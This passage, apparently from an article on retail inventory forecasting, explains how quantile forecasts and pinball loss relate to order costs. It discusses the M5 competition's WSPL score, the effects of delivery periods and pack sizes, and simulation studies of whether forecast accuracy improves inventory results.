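The best order quantity is the quantile of demand at *p*, because the true quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss. In this problem, the pinball loss directly measures money lost.

If a missed sale costs $3 and a leftover unit costs $1, *p* is 0.75. Under Forecast A, the store should order two units. If customers want three, the cost is $3, and if they want none, it is $2. Each cost is four times the pinball loss at 0.75 in the earlier table (0.750 and 0.500).

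*Stockpyl*, a tutorial on inventory software (Snyder, 2023), uses a shortage cost of 0.70, a holding cost of 0.18, and normally distributed demand with mean 50 and standard deviation 8. Here *p* is 0.795 and the best order is 56.6 units, with an expected cost of 2.00. Ordering the mean would cost 2.81, but ordering at either of the nearest M5 probability levels, 0.75 or 0.835, would cost only about 1% more than the best order.

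### Where the link to the official score breaks

A store with these costs needs only one quantile per item, while the WSPL averages the pinball losses at nine. The four quantiles below the median suit items for which a leftover costs more than a missed sale. The 0.975 quantile suits items for which a missed sale costs 39 times as much as a leftover. A retailer could choose the published entry with the lowest pinball loss at the probability level closest to its own *p*, which might not be the entry with the best WSPL.

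Delivery schedules cause a larger problem. If a store orders once a week and deliveries take three days, each order has to last until the next one arrives, so the store needs a quantile of demand over ten days. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, use a standard formula for the stock to order up to:

*μ* × (*L* + *R*) + *z* × *σ* × √(*L* + *R*),

where *L* is the delivery time, *R* is the time between orders, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of demand per period, and *z* is the standard normal quantile at the chosen probability level. The square root is correct only if demand in each period is independent of demand in the others.

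Adding up daily quantiles can give absurd order quantities. Suppose customers want one unit of an item on 30% of days and none on the rest.

| Probability level | Daily quantile | Ten daily quantiles added | True ten-day quantile, independent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

If busy days come in runs, even 4 is too low. For example, the chance of a sale might be 10% a day in half of all ten-day periods and 50% a day in the other half. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which kind of period is coming would submit the same daily quantiles, but the 0.75 quantile for ten days would be 5.

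Steady bias also matters more over a delivery period than on a single day. If an item's daily demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 units and a forecast is always 0.3 units too low, the bias is a fifth of a standard deviation each day. Over ten independent days, it adds up to three units, or 0.63 standard deviations of total demand. The WSPL scores each day separately, so it understates how much the bias affects stock decisions.

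### Pack sizes

The M5 organisers wrote that small gains in accuracy lead to considerable reductions in inventory, and Theodorou and colleagues repeat the claim. Kolassa replies that the three studies cited for it don't apply to supermarkets. One used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company, another dealt with aircraft spare parts, and the third used cost settings that he considers very unrealistic for retail.

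Kolassa's main objection is that stores often have to order in packs. If a store has no stock and can only order packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units both lead it to order one pack. Among 929 products at a European retailer, he found that stores could order only 18% as single units. The most common pack size was 12 units (41% of products), and the largest was 100. In his rerun of M5 with simple count benchmarks, between 73% and 90% of the 0.975 quantile forecasts were six units or fewer, depending on the method. Many different forecasts would therefore lead to an order of one pack or none.

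These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they compare packs with quantiles for a single day, while stores usually order for more than one day. They also combine one retailer's packs with another's sales. Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, where the quantities can be much larger than a pack. Lokad reaches a similar conclusion from its work with retailers, and says that the financial effect of a 5% reduction in pinball loss would be "almost unnoticeable", even for Walmart. Lokad's entry finished 5% behind the winner, so it has some reason to favor that view.

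### Simulations of stock decisions

Robette (2023), in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, simulated the orders that different forecasts would lead to. The website Demand Planning gives results for about 130 sets of M5 forecasts, including the 50 published Uncertainty entries. The simulated stores ordered weekly with a three-day delivery time, and the pack sizes, profit margins and service targets came from outside sources.

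| Effect of switching to a more accurate forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No change in the order or its economic result | 80% |
| Better economic result | 12.6% |
| Worse economic result | 7.3% |

Better forecasts still produced a net gain. The article reports $8,376 in value created and $3,251 in value lost. It also says the losses reduced the gain by about 28%, which is correct only if the $8,376 already excludes them. The results support Kolassa's point about packs, but the packs were assumed, and the accuracy measures were for point forecasts and did not include the WSPL. The published forecasts also cover only 28 days, enough for about four weekly orders per item.

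Two of the M5 organisers have since qualified the claim about inventory. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated orders based on quantile forecasts of the M5 series and found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best choice, especially for intermittent items and short delivery times. One likely reason is that forecasting too high does little harm when surplus stock is cheap.

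Marik and colleagues report a more favourable result for accuracy. They ran seven forecasting models on one food department in California, with a surplus cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 5. A neural network cut the average daily cost by 18.7% compared with the naive forecast. However, their simulated stores ordered the point forecast regardless of the costs, when they should have ordered the 0.833 quantile. Ordering the point forecast favours models that forecast too high. The network and a boosted-tree model had the same mean absolute error, 1.293 units, but the network's cost was 3.67 and the boosted-tree model's was 3.85, because more of the network's error was surplus.

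Chin and colleagues ranked 38 methods by accuracy and by how often the resulting stock met demand in full. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.36 on monthly sales of 250 M5 items and −0.58 on spare parts from an industrial supplier. For the spare parts, methods that forecast too much gave better service. But those that met the service target resulted in 1.2 to 1.5 times as much stock as the naive method, so a high service ranking doesn't show that a method is worth its cost.

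Retailers can run this kind of test on their own data. *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters* (Kolassa, 2023) provides a framework for it, and Robette and Warembourg suggest in a later issue of *Foresight* how to identify the series where a better forecast is most likely to be worthwhile. Competition organisers can also score stock decisions directly. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes an entry to VN2, the successor to VN1. Entrants in VN2 placed weekly orders with a two-week delivery time, and the winner was the entrant with the lowest total cost from lost sales and holding stock.
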